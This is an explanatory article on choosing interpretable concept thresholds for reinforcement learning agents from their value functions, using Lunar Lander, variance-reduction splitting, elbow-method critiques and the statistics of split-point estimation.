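# Choosing interpretable concept boundaries from a reinforcement learning agent's value function

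## What is a concept boundary, and what can a value function say about it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have used it to play games, steer robots and tilt the antennas of mobile phone networks. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside it why it acts as it does. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to describe an agent's behaviour in terms people understand.

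Some methods for explaining an agent's behaviour use concepts, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the craft is descending fast". An agent that flies a craft receives the vertical speed as a number on a continuous scale, so somebody has to decide at which number "fast" begins before using the word to explain what the agent does. That number is a concept boundary. People can pick it themselves, take it from the statistics of the data, or look for it in the agent's value function, which is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come.

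### States, rewards and values

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the setting that this work shares. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is a list of measured quantities called state features, and chooses an action. The environment (a game, a simulator, or a real machine) then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy may always choose the same action in a given state, or it may choose among the actions with certain probabilities.

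The agent aims for a high return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, gamma (γ), between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 received a hundred steps from now adds about 37 to the return.

Two functions say how much return to expect. The value function, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions, here in slightly simpler notation:

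V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Q(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

E is the average over all random outcomes, r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and the vertical bar means "given that". The two lines differ only in the first action, which is chosen by the policy in V but can be any action in Q.

An agent with good action values needs no separate policy, because it can act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest Q. The value of a state is then its largest action value, V(s) = max Q(s,a). Q-learning, a common algorithm, starts from rough guesses of Q and corrects them after every step. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

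The true V and Q depend on a policy and its environment. In a task of any size, an agent has only a trained network that estimates them, called the critic, and its estimates may be wrong. The name comes from "actor-critic" methods, in which one network picks the actions and another estimates their value, but it also suits the single Q network of a greedy agent.

### Lunar Lander

Studies in this literature often use Lunar Lander, a small simulated task in which the agent has to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. The rules are on its reference page, Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*. The craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push. The state has eight features: horizontal and vertical position (the pad is at 0, 0), horizontal and vertical speed, the craft's angle and turning speed, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg is touching the ground. In the discrete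 version, the agent has four actions: do nothing, fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, or fire the right one.

The reward at each step rises as the lander gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as the lander tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine thrust subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds another 100 points, and a crash subtracts 100. An episode ends when the lander crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest, and it counts as solved if it totals at least 200 points.

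According to the same page, the units of the state are inconsistent, so anyone naming a threshold needs to know the conversions. Multiplying the raw vertical speed by 7.5 gives units per second, and the factor for height is about 6.7. A raw vertical speed of -0.48 therefore means the craft is falling at 3.6 units per second.

### Why a speed has no name

Concept-based explanation began with image models. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that image datasets already contain concepts such as "dog" or "texture", so researchers could match single neurons against an existing list. Reinforcement learning environments often supply only coordinates and velocities, and a value such as a vertical speed of -0.48 has no name of its own. The word "fast" covers a range of speeds, but it has no agreed boundary,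 and a sensible boundary depends on the task. For example, a speed that is harmless at the top of the screen can cause a crash just above the ground.

The usual remedy is to cut each feature into intervals. Jiang and colleagues define an atomic concept as a function that equals 1 when one state feature lies in a given interval and 0 otherwise. For example, they call a height between 0 and 0.52 "low altitude". Atomic concepts combine through "and", "or" and "not" into longer formulas, so a few intervals can yield a large vocabulary. Three thresholds on one feature give four atomic concepts. Jiang and colleagues obtained three thresholds for the lander's vertical speed with an algorithm that searches for places where the critic's estimates differ most on either side, then named the four intervals. The middle column below converts their thresholds, assuming they are in the environment's raw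 numbers.

| Raw vertical speed | Units per second | Name |
|---|---|---|
| below -0.66 | falling faster than 4.95 | "fast descent" |
| -0.66 to -0.48 | falling at 3.6 to 4.95 | "slow descent" |
| -0.48 to 0.07 | from falling at 3.6 to rising at 0.5 | "stable hovering" |
| above 0.07 | rising faster than 0.5 | "ascent" |

The researchers chose labels for the thresholds that came out of the value function, and some labels fit better than others. A label can mislead even when the algorithm has put the threshold exactly where it should. For example, "stable hovering" includes a lander that is dropping at 3.5 units per second. At that speed, it would reach the ground in about three seconds from a raw height of 1.5, the top of the range that Jiang and colleagues list.

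### Who sets the thresholds

In most work, a person chooses the concept boundaries. For example, Das, Chernova and Kim's *State2Explanation* (2023) describes a system that explained Lunar Lander moves in sentences such as "fire left engine because it decreases tilt". Several reasons applied at nearly every step, which made the sentences too long to be useful. To shorten them, an expert looked at recorded flights of a well-trained agent and set thresholds where its engine firing changed. The agent began to fire its left engine to correct its drift at a horizontal position of about 0.15, so the expert used 0.15 as the threshold for mentioning position. For tilt, the expert chose 0.01 and -0.05, where the agent started to alternate between its left and right engines. Das and colleagues checked how many reasons other thresholds would have filtered out and found their own choices reasonable. They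 left automatic thresholds to future work, along with testing how other thresholds would affect people reading the explanations.

Three years later, Raman and colleagues write that people who build concept-based agents still select the concepts manually, by choosing some, training an agent on them, measuring how well it does and choosing again. Their algorithm automates the selection, but somebody first has to supply the candidate concepts, including the thresholds that define them. For a pole-balancing task, they set two thresholds each for position and angle and four for each of the two speeds, which makes 12 concepts. For a simulated diabetes patient whose insulin the agent controls, they describe the thresholds on blood glucose and the other features as "hand-specified".

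*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests, to sort states by how dangerous they are. A standard learning algorithm builds the tree from tests that compare a single variable with a constant. Users can add their own tests, such as one on the distance to the unsafe region, because these often make the explanation more intuitive. This is a fair argument for keeping people involved, since an expert's concept already has a meaning and may combine several features in a way that no test of a single feature can match.

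Raman and colleagues note that choosing concepts by hand takes expertise, time and money, that the workload grows with the number of candidate concepts, and that an agent restricted to the chosen concepts is not guaranteed to perform well. If the agent sees images, the images also need labels. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained agents that first translate an image into concepts and then act on the concepts alone. The researchers chose the concepts for each task beforehand, but a person or a program still had to label individual images with the concepts' values. An earlier method used 1 to 15 million such labels per task, which Ye and colleagues reduced to between 300 and 5,000. They also tried using GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to do the labelling. It worked reasonably well in two simple grid worlds. In the pole-balancing task, where the concepts are continuous quantities,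 the resulting agent earned less than a quarter of the maximum reward, which Ye and colleagues attributed partly to the continuous scale. Newer models may do better. Lunar Lander needs no such labelling because the simulator reports every feature as a number, so the remaining difficulty is choosing the thresholds.

Jiang and colleagues raise a different objection, that a hand-set threshold is subjective and often fails to match the control logic the agent has learned. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turned verbal explanations of an agent into rules and counted how often the rules picked the same action as the agent. One set of explanations used the median of each feature as its threshold, and the other placed thresholds where the agent's actions differed most between the two sides. In Lunar Lander, the median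 thresholds gave 33.8 percent agreement and the action-based thresholds gave 49.0 percent. Both figures are low, but the gap is large given that only the placement of the thresholds changed.

Terra and colleagues also explain why the median can be a poor threshold. If many states lie close to it, the cut separates nearly identical cases. The same concern applies to the scheme in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which places thresholds at quantiles so that each interval of a feature holds an equal share of the data. Quantiles remove the need to choose thresholds individually, but they depend on how often the agent visits a region, regardless of what happens there.

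There is little evidence to settle which kind of threshold serves people best. Saulières surveyed papers up to 2024 and counted 238 that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning. Only 55 of them compared their explanations with those of another method in the field, and only 55 ran a user study.

### Three things a boundary might mark

Someone who reads that the lander fired its main engine "because it was descending fast" will assume that something changes at the speed where "fast" begins. That change could be one of three things.

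A concept's threshold may mark a change in the agent's estimate of its return, in the return it actually gets, or in its action. We can check for a change in the estimate by feeding recorded states to the critic and comparing its outputs on the two sides of the threshold. To check for a change in the actual return, we have to run the agent many times from states on each side and add up the discounted rewards, because the critic only estimates the return. If the threshold marks a change in action, it should lie on or near the decision boundary, the set of states at which the chosen action switches.

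Writers on the subject easily switch between claims about outcomes, actions and values. Das and colleagues describe their thresholds as turning points in the agent's ability to reach its goal, which is a claim about real outcomes, but they located them by watching the engines, which is evidence about actions. Jiang and colleagues measure the critic's estimates and write that the resulting vocabulary "captures strategic decision boundaries relevant to the agent's value assessment". A link between values and actions is plausible here because their agent is greedy, so both come from the same four Q estimates. But the link is not guaranteed, because a state's value depends on how high the best estimate is, while the action depends on which estimate is best.

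The candidates could give different boundaries for the lander's height. The expert in the study by Das and colleagues set no threshold on height because the agent descended in a steady line, with no visible turning point in its behaviour. The value-based method of Jiang and colleagues put three cuts on height, at 0.52, 0.91 and 1.37. We would expect this difference if expected return changes with height while the agent's behaviour does not, but the comparison proves nothing by itself because the two groups trained different agents on different versions of the task.

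Terra and colleagues give an opposite example from telecommunications. Their agent tilts antennas, and 0.4 points of its reward depend on whether the signal quality exceeds 13 decibels. An expert might well call anything above 13 "high". But if the agent takes several different actions around 13, and its actions separate cleanly only at 10, a threshold of 10 describes its behaviour better. An engineer needs the threshold of 13 to understand what the agent is rewarded for, but the threshold of 10 to predict its next action. A threshold taken from the critic can serve both purposes only if estimated return, real return and action all change at the same point.

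## How does variance reduction turn values into thresholds?

The method of Jiang and colleagues places thresholds using only the critic's value estimates for a large set of recorded states. It cuts each state feature at the points that best separate high values from low ones. This requires no expert and no record of the agent's action in each state. The researchers use their own judgement to decide how many intervals to keep and what to call them.

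### From flights to pairs of numbers

The trained agent plays many episodes, and the researchers save the states it visits. They then assign each state the agent's estimate of its value, which is V(s) for an actor-critic agent and the largest action value, max Q(s,a), for a Q-learning agent. For example, if the Q-network's four outputs for a state of the lander are 41, 38, 52 and 40, the state gets the value 52. The researchers don't use the other three outputs or the rewards the agent later collected.

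To cut one feature, such as vertical speed, the algorithm uses only each state's speed and value. These can be drawn as a scatter plot with speed along the bottom, value up the side and one dot for each state. Dots at the same speed can have very different values, because two landers can fall equally fast while one is upright above the pad and the other is tilted and drifting away. The algorithm doesn't correct for such differences. It looks for the vertical line that leaves the dots on each side as close as possible to that side's average value.

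### Scoring a single cut

The measure of closeness is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Jiang and colleagues score a candidate threshold τ by its variance reduction:

VR(τ) = Var(D) − [ (|D_L| / |D|) · Var(D_L) + (|D_R| / |D|) · Var(D_R) ]

D is the set of all states. D_L contains the states whose feature is at or below τ, and D_R contains the rest. The bars denote the number of states in a set, and Var is the variance of the critic's values within it. The term in square brackets is the variance that remains after the cut, with each side weighted by its share of the states.

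To apply the formula to a small example, suppose six states have feature values of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the critic's value estimates for them are 2, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 10, respectively. The mean estimate is 6. The squared distances from the mean are 16, 16, 9, 9, 16 and 16, which add up to 82, so the variance is 82/6, or about 13.67.

A cut after the third state leaves the values 2, 2 and 3 on the left and 9, 10 and 10 on the right. Each group has a variance of only 0.22, so the weighted average is also 0.22, and the cut removes 13.44 of the original variance. A cut after the second state removes only 8.00. The left group, 2 and 2, has no variance, but the right group contains 3, 9, 10 and 10, with a variance of 8.5. Since that group holds four of the six states, the weighted average is 5.67. The table gives all five possible cuts.

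| Cut after state | Mean value on the left | Mean value on the right | Variance left over | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 6.80 | 10.47 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 5.67 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 9.67 | 0.22 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 5.67 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 10.00 | 10.47 | 3.20 |

The algorithm keeps the cut after the third state. Any threshold from 3 up to just below 4 produces the same two groups, and programs commonly use the midpoint, 3.5. Because all thresholds between two neighbouring measurements produce the same groups, a set of 100,000 states allows at most 99,999 different cuts on a feature.

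A little algebra gives a shorter formula for the same score:

VR(τ) = p_L · p_R · (V̄_L − V̄_R)²

Here p_L and p_R are the shares of states to the left and right of the cut, and V̄_L and V̄_R are the mean values of those two groups. For the cut after the third state, this gives ½ · ½ · 7.33², again 13.44.

In the shorter formula, a cut scores higher when the two sides differ more in average value and when it divides the states more evenly. The product of the shares is 0.25 for an even split but about 0.01 for a cut that separates one percent of the states from the rest, so the second cut needs a gap in value about five times as large to reach the same score. The thresholds therefore depend on how often the agent visits different states as well as on the critic's value estimates, which matters when judging whether they mark real changes in value.

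### Repeating the cut

One threshold gives two intervals. To get more, the algorithm searches each interval for its best cut in the same way. In the six-state example, the best cut on the left separates 2 and 2 from 3, and the best cut on the right separates 9 from 10 and 10. The three cuts make four intervals with no variance within any of them. Each of the two later cuts removes only 0.11 from the overall variance, compared with 13.44 for the first.

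Each finished interval becomes an atomic concept. Because the intervals cover the whole range without overlapping, exactly one of a feature's atomic concepts is true in any state.

The procedure is a regression tree, a standard tool for predicting a number by applying a series of thresholds. The general method is described in *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the programming library scikit-learn. For each candidate threshold, the program computes the squared error that would remain in the two groups, weighted by their size. It keeps the threshold with the smallest remaining error, then repeats the search inside each group. The threshold with the smallest remaining error also reduces variance the most, because the variance before the cut is the same for every candidate. Jiang and colleagues add the choice of target, which is the critic's value.

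Jiang and colleagues also restrict the tree by partitioning each feature separately. An ordinary regression tree may use a different feature at every step, so it could split on vertical speed only for landers below a certain height. With their restriction, the threshold for "fast descent" is the same near the ground as at the top of the screen. This keeps the vocabulary small and easy to state. Any dependence of speed on height can only be expressed later, when they combine atomic concepts to describe single neurons.

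The search is greedy, meaning that it picks the best cut available at each step. According to the scikit-learn page, a series of such choices may not produce the best tree overall. Suppose the six values were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The best first cut falls in the middle, and the second then has to divide one of the halves, which leaves a variance of 0.42. Cutting after the second and fourth states would also give three intervals, but would leave a variance of only 0.25.

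### Choosing the number of intervals

The algorithm can go on cutting for as long as the values inside an interval differ, so the researchers need a rule for when to stop. Jiang and colleagues measure how well K intervals reproduce the critic's values. They replace the value of every state with the mean of its interval and compute the average squared error, which they call the reconstruction error:

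L(K) = (1/N) · Σⱼ Σ_{s in Iⱼ} (V(s) − V̄ⱼ)²

N is the number of states, Iⱼ is the j-th interval and V̄ⱼ is the mean value in that interval. The inner sum runs over the states of one interval and the outer sum over all K intervals. On the scatter plot, the interval means form a staircase, and L(K) is the average squared vertical distance from each dot to the staircase.

This is the leftover variance from the square bracket of the first formula, extended from two groups to K. With a single interval, L(1) is the variance of all the values, so the error curves of all features start at the same height if we compute them on the same states. If a feature's curve hardly falls, we learn little about the critic's estimate from that feature alone.

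The table below shows the errors in the six-state example. The last column is the square root of the error, which is easier to read because it is in the same units as the value.

| Intervals K | Reconstruction error L(K) | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.67 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Jiang and colleagues choose K with the elbow method. They plot this error against K and look for the bend after which further intervals bring little improvement. In the six-state example, the bend is at K = 2, because the second interval reduces the error by 13.44 and the third and fourth reduce it by only 0.11 each. They write that they select K by minimising the error, but that rule alone would always favour more intervals, since another cut on the same states can never raise the error.

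The elbow method comes from cluster analysis, where researchers use it to decide how many groups a set of points contains. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, explains that the method relies on diminishing returns. If the data consist of three well-separated groups, the error drops steeply up to the third group and then flattens, because any further group only splits a true one. Schubert traces the method to Thorndike, who proposed it in 1953 and already doubted that the curves gave much support for any particular number.

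K-means clustering groups points by the same measurements that its error is based on, whereas here the groups are intervals of speed or height and the error concerns the critic's value. But the stopping rule is the same, and so is its main weakness, which is that the curve bends in much the same way for data that contain no groups. Schubert adds that stretching either axis can change where a person sees the elbow. Choosing K from a plot is therefore still partly a judgement about how many words a reader can use.

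### The Lunar Lander thresholds

Jiang and colleagues applied the procedure to a deep Q-network (DQN) agent, which uses a neural network to estimate the action values in Q-learning. The network had three fully connected layers of 64 units each. They chose a small network because larger ones earned similar rewards but had neurons that matched the concepts less closely. The trained agent performed almost optimally.

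They collected 100,000 transitions to generate the concepts. A transition records one time step, including the states before and after it. They computed the reconstruction error on a validation set of 10,000 states, saw an elbow at K = 4, and used that value for all six continuous features. That makes 18 thresholds and 24 atomic concepts. The two leg contacts need no thresholds. Blackjack, the other task in the paper, needed none either, because the player's total and the dealer's card are whole numbers and each number can serve as a concept.

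The table below lists all the thresholds. The converted values use Farama Foundation's scale factors for the simulator, with angles converted from radians to degrees. The last column gives Jiang and colleagues' descriptions of some of the intervals.

| Feature | Raw thresholds | Converted thresholds | Descriptions in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | -0.02, 0.12, 0.23 | -0.2, 1.2, 2.3 units | lowest interval: "far-left region" |
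| Height | 0.52, 0.91, 1.37 | 3.5, 6.1, 9.1 units | lowest: "low altitude"; highest: "high altitude" |
| Horizontal speed | -0.61, -0.34, 0.48 | -3.05, -1.7, 2.4 units per second | highest: "high horizontal velocity" |
| Vertical speed | -0.66, -0.48, 0.07 | -4.95, -3.6, 0.5 units per second | from lowest to highest: "fast descent", "slow descent", "stable hovering", "ascent" |
| Angle | -0.08, 0.07, 0.13 | -4.6, 4.0, 7.4 degrees | none |
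| Turning speed | 0.00, 0.004, 0.09 | 0, 0.6, 12.9 degrees per second | none |

The conversion assumes that Jiang and colleagues report speeds as raw numbers, although they label them "unit/s" and "rad/s", which would need no conversion if taken literally. Their heights must be raw numbers, because their range stops at 1.5. In Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the program file of an older release of the simulator, the craft starts at a raw height of 1.41, which is 9.4 units above its landing position. The speeds come from the same list of raw numbers, so they are probably unconverted too.

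The thresholds lie far from those that would divide each range evenly. Jiang and colleagues list a range of -2.5 to 2.5 for vertical speed, which four equal intervals would divide at -1.25, 0 and 1.25. The three value-based thresholds all fall between -0.66 and 0.07, within about 15 percent of the range. They therefore divide moderate descents finely and put all climbs faster than 0.07 in one interval.

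Jiang and colleagues find that the thresholds agree well with human intuition, citing vertical speed as an example. The case is weaker for some other features. In *lunar_lander.py*, the landing pad extends from -0.2 to 0.2 in raw horizontal position. The "far-left region" begins at -0.02, so it includes a lander that is still above the pad and almost exactly at its centre. The threshold at 0.23 is easier to interpret because it lies just beyond the pad's right edge. Turning speed has an interval from 0 to 0.004, which is hard to describe with an everyday word because it covers rotation in one direction at less than 0.6 degrees per second.

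### Two mismatches in the published thresholds

The paper's text and table do not fully match. For vertical speed, the text lists thresholds at -0.48 and 0.07 but names four intervals, which require three thresholds. The table gives the missing one, -0.66.

The mismatch for height is more awkward. Jiang and colleagues number each feature's intervals from lowest to highest, so Y₄, the highest interval for height, should begin at the third threshold, 1.37. But when they describe what individual neurons respond to, they explain Y₄ as a height above 0.91. They do this for two neurons, so it is unlikely to be a typo. According to the table, heights above 0.91 cover two intervals, Y₃ and Y₄.

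The lander starts at an altitude of 1.41, only slightly above the table's boundary of 1.37. If it began with no vertical speed and fired no engine, it would fall to 1.37 in about a quarter of a second (12 frames of the simulation) and to 0.91 in about 0.8 seconds (41 frames). The random push at the start makes these times longer or shorter. With a boundary of 1.37, "high altitude" means little more than "the flight has just begun", whereas with 0.91 it covers the upper third of the descent. The researchers have published their code, so it should be possible to check which boundary the neuron descriptions used.

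### What the procedure replaced

In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues designed the atomic concepts by hand and left automatic concept identification to future work. One of their formulas combines intervals they chose for horizontal position (-0.25 to 0 and 0.25 to 0.4), angle (-1 to -0.15 and 0.15 to 1), and horizontal speed (-0.4 to 0.2).

Both versions appear to report the same test on the same network. When the researchers move a lander from a horizontal position of 0.27 to -0.24, one neuron's activation falls from 4.00 to -4.48, and the agent switches from the left engine to the main engine. These numbers agree to two decimal places in both versions, so the two sets of intervals very probably describe a single trained agent, and we can compare them directly.

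Some value-based thresholds are close to the hand-set ones. Horizontal position has one at 0.23, compared with the hand-set 0.25, and angle has one at 0.13, about one degree from the hand-set 0.15. Others differ more. The hand-set angle thresholds were symmetrical, at -0.15 and 0.15, but the only value-based threshold for a negative angle is -0.08. For horizontal speed, the value-based threshold nearest to the hand-set 0.2 is 0.48.

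The reconstruction error offers one way to judge which boundary is better, which their positions alone do not show. It can be computed for any set of intervals, whoever chose them. In the six-state example, a hand-set threshold at 2.5 would leave an error of 5.67, compared with 0.22 for the threshold at 3.5. Anyone with the recorded states and the critic could run the same comparison on the lander's hand-set intervals, using equal numbers of intervals so that neither set gains from having more cuts. The result would show which set reproduces the critic's estimates more closely.

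## Do the thresholds mark real changes in value?

A set of intervals can reproduce the critic's values closely even if the value doesn't change sharply at any of the boundaries. Variance reduction cannot guarantee a sharp change, even with a perfect critic, because it compares the average values of two whole groups and ignores how steeply the value changes where the groups meet. Yet Jiang and colleagues describe the algorithm as finding "thresholds where the expected return exhibits significant variation". Someone who hears that a lander is in "fast descent" will likewise assume that its prospects worsen sharply around the threshold of -0.66.

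### A straight line has a best cut

Suppose a feature x takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, and the value function is V(x) = x. The value rises at the same rate everywhere, so no point has a better claim to be a boundary than any other. The algorithm finds one anyway. With a cut at t, the mean value is t/2 on the left and (1 + t)/2 on the right, so the gap between the means is ½ wherever the cut falls. The shorter formula for variance reduction then gives

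VR(t) = t(1 − t) · (½)² = t(1 − t)/4

A cut at t = 0.5 removes the most variance, 1/16. The variance of all the values is 1/12, so the cut removes 75 percent of it. That percentage alone does not show that 0.5 separates two distinct kinds of state.

*When does Subagging Work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2024) attributes this result to the product of the shares of the data on each side of the cut, which pulls the best cut towards the middle of the range whatever the shape of the curve. For V(x) = x², the best cut is at 0.64, although the curve is steepest at 1.

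Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, give a condition that the best single cut d satisfies on any continuous curve:

V(d) = (V̄_L + V̄_R) / 2

Here V(d) is the average value of the states whose feature equals d. V(d) must lie halfway between the means of the two groups. If it were closer to the left mean, the states just to the right of the cut would fit better on the left, and moving the cut would reduce the error. The condition does not involve the slope of the curve.

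Cuts do tend to fall where the value changes sharply. Banerjee and McKeague tested their methods on an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends and rises steeply around 0.5, where the best cut falls. But the best cut for the straight line is also at 0.5, so the position of a threshold does not distinguish the two. The share of variance removed is a little more informative. It is 75 percent for the straight line, 91 percent for the S-shaped curve, and 100 percent for a vertical step. In real data, the values at each x also vary with the other features, which lowers all these percentages, so the comparison works only on the averaged curve.

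### An elbow without groups

The straight line also produces an elbow. If we divide it into K equal intervals, the variance within each is 1/K² of the original. The middle column of the table shows the remaining error, and the right-hand column shows the error for Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, which halves one interval at a time.

| Intervals K | Error left with equal intervals | Error left with repeated best cuts |
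|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 3.9% |

With equal intervals, the error curve seems to level off at 3 or 4. With repeated cuts, it bends clearly at 4, because the fourth interval removes 9.4 percentage points of error and the fifth only 1.2. Scatter from other features would add the same amount of error to every row, so the drops would not change. Jiang and colleagues report a "clear" elbow at K = 4. Their lander's values need not lie on straight lines, but a straight line would also have produced an elbow at 4, so the elbow is not evidence that each feature has four natural ranges.

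Schubert found the same weakness in cluster analysis by applying eight automatic elbow rules to evenly spread points with no groups. All eight rules gave 4 clusters when the maximum allowed was 10, and from 4 to 6 when it was 25.

Schubert recommends several alternatives, including the variance ratio criterion. It divides the variance explained per additional interval by the variance left over, adjusted for the number of data points. For a straight line without scatter, the score is (K + 1)(N − K), where N is the number of states. It rises until K is about N/2, which is clearly too many to be a natural number of words. But if the scatter is as large as the line's variance, the score peaks at K = 2, which wrongly indicates two groups. Another alternative, the gap statistic, compares the error with that of random data without groups. In Schubert's test, it did not classify the evenly spread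 points as a single group, but a similar comparison is useful for concept boundaries. The baseline would be a straight line with the same amount of scatter.

### Features that matter only together

The algorithm can also miss changes that are both large and abrupt, because it cuts each feature separately. Suppose two features, x and y, are spread evenly between -1 and 1. The value is +1 when they have the same sign and -1 when their signs differ. Crossing x = 0 then always changes the value by 2. But at any given x, half the states have a value of +1 and half have a value of -1, so every cut on x leaves a mean of 0 on both sides and does not reduce the variance. The same is true of y, although cutting both features at 0 would explain all the variance.

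The lander may have a milder version of this problem. Leaning left helps a craft that has drifted to the right of the pad, because the main engine then pushes it back, but hurts one that has drifted to the left. If position and angle mattered only in combination, neither would yield a useful threshold. A feature whose reconstruction error barely falls may therefore be irrelevant, or it may matter a great deal in combination with another.

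Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, study the same-sign function for features with two possible values. They call the problem a "marginal signal bottleneck" because a greedy tree cannot detect either feature until it has split on the other. Greedy trees sometimes get past this bottleneck by luck. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that a greedy tree places its first cut on same-sign data at random, then places its second, on the other feature, exactly in the middle. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) illustrates that a tree that plans two cuts ahead does not need luck. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm cannot get past the bottleneck in either way, because it ignores the cuts on one feature when it chooses those on another.

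A greedy tree can detect a feature that has only a small effect on its own, though Tan and colleagues show that it may need at least on the order of 1/α² samples if the effect has size α. With 100,000 states, even a weak effect would probably produce a threshold, but the variance reduction from that threshold could greatly understate how much the feature matters.

### The agent's habits move the cuts

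The group means in Banerjee and McKeague's condition are averages over the states the agent has visited, so a cut can move when the agent visits states with different frequencies, even if the value function stays the same. In the earlier example of V(x) = x, the best cut moves from 0.50 to 0.38 if the visit frequency falls linearly from its highest point at x = 0 to zero at x = 1.

| Average value at x | Visits | First cut | Steepest point | Variance removed |
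|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | evenly spread | 0.50 | none | 75% |
| x² | evenly spread | 0.64 | 1.00 | 77% |
| S-shaped curve | evenly spread | 0.50 | 0.50 | 91% |
| x | mostly at low x | 0.38 | none | 72% |

A skilled lander rarely falls out of control, so its flight records contain few very fast descents. This may partly explain why all three thresholds for vertical speed are so close together. Repeating the search with the states weighted so that every narrow band of speeds counts equally would test this. If the thresholds moved a long way, that would mean their original positions depended heavily on how often the agent travels at each speed.

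Chance can also affect where a threshold falls when a feature is best in the middle of its range. For V(x) = x² between -1 and 1, Banerjee and McKeague show that cuts at -0.71 and 0.71 are equally good, so small random variations in the data decide which comes first. They advise against using a single cut unless the curve has an overall trend. The lander's horizontal position probably follows a similar curve turned upside down, with the highest values above the pad. The published thresholds of -0.02, 0.12 and 0.23 are not symmetric around the pad's centre at 0. The agent may behave asymmetrically, or chance may have decided between nearly equal cuts. Jiang and colleagues report no error margins or repeated runs that could distinguish these explanations.

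### How precisely data can locate a cut

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, proved that estimates of the best cut improve slowly with more data when the curve is smooth. The typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, whereas the error of an ordinary average shrinks with the square root. Making a threshold ten times as precise therefore takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for an average. Bühlmann and Yu found the same rate for later cuts.

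A rough calculation explains the cube root. Where value changes smoothly, the true score is flat at its peak, so moving the cut a small distance δ from the best position lowers the score in proportion to δ². The random error in comparing the two positions comes only from the observations between them and is proportional to √(δ/n). The two positions cannot be reliably distinguished until δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which requires δ to be larger than about n^(−1/3). At a real jump, the score falls in proportion to δ, and the same calculation gives an error of about 1/n. Sharp changes are therefore easy to locate, and a threshold that stays uncertain despite plenty of data probably lies on a smooth stretch.

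Banerjee and McKeague corrected part of Bühlmann and Yu's result and used the corrected version to build confidence intervals. They tested these on noisy observations of the S-shaped curve, with a feature running from 0 to 1. One type that performed well was about 0.35 wide with 75 observations and still 0.07 wide with 2,000.

Banerjee and McKeague also analysed a threshold with political consequences. Florida needed a limit on phosphorus in the Everglades, and ecologists had proposed using the best cut in a graph of plant density against phosphorus. In 340 measurements of one plant, density fell fairly steadily as phosphorus rose, with no abrupt change. The best cut was at 12.8 parts per billion, but the 95 percent interval ran from 8.5 to 17.1 by one method and from 7.1 to 26.1 by another. Banerjee and McKeague acknowledge the objection that such a cut is a statistical construct with only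 a crude relation to the biology, but defend it as useful until the biology is better understood.

Jiang and colleagues had far more data, with 100,000 transitions, but successive states of one flight are nearly identical. If a flight lasts a few hundred steps, those transitions come from only a few hundred flights, and the thresholds are less certain than 100,000 independent samples would make them.

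When a feature has hardly any effect, the best cut tends to fall near one end of the range, because the average value of a few states can differ greatly from the rest by chance. Statisticians call this end-cut preference. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) analyses it for data with no signal, and *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) shows that it persists when there is a signal but it is too weak relative to the noise. Later cuts are especially prone to this because the value varies less within a short interval.

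An ordinary significance test does not help much. The algorithm chose the threshold because the two sides differed, so a test that ignores this choice will find differences too often. *Tree-Values* (Neufeld et al., 2022) derives a test that accounts for this choice. But even the corrected test would find a difference if value rose in a straight line, because the two halves of the line do differ in average value.

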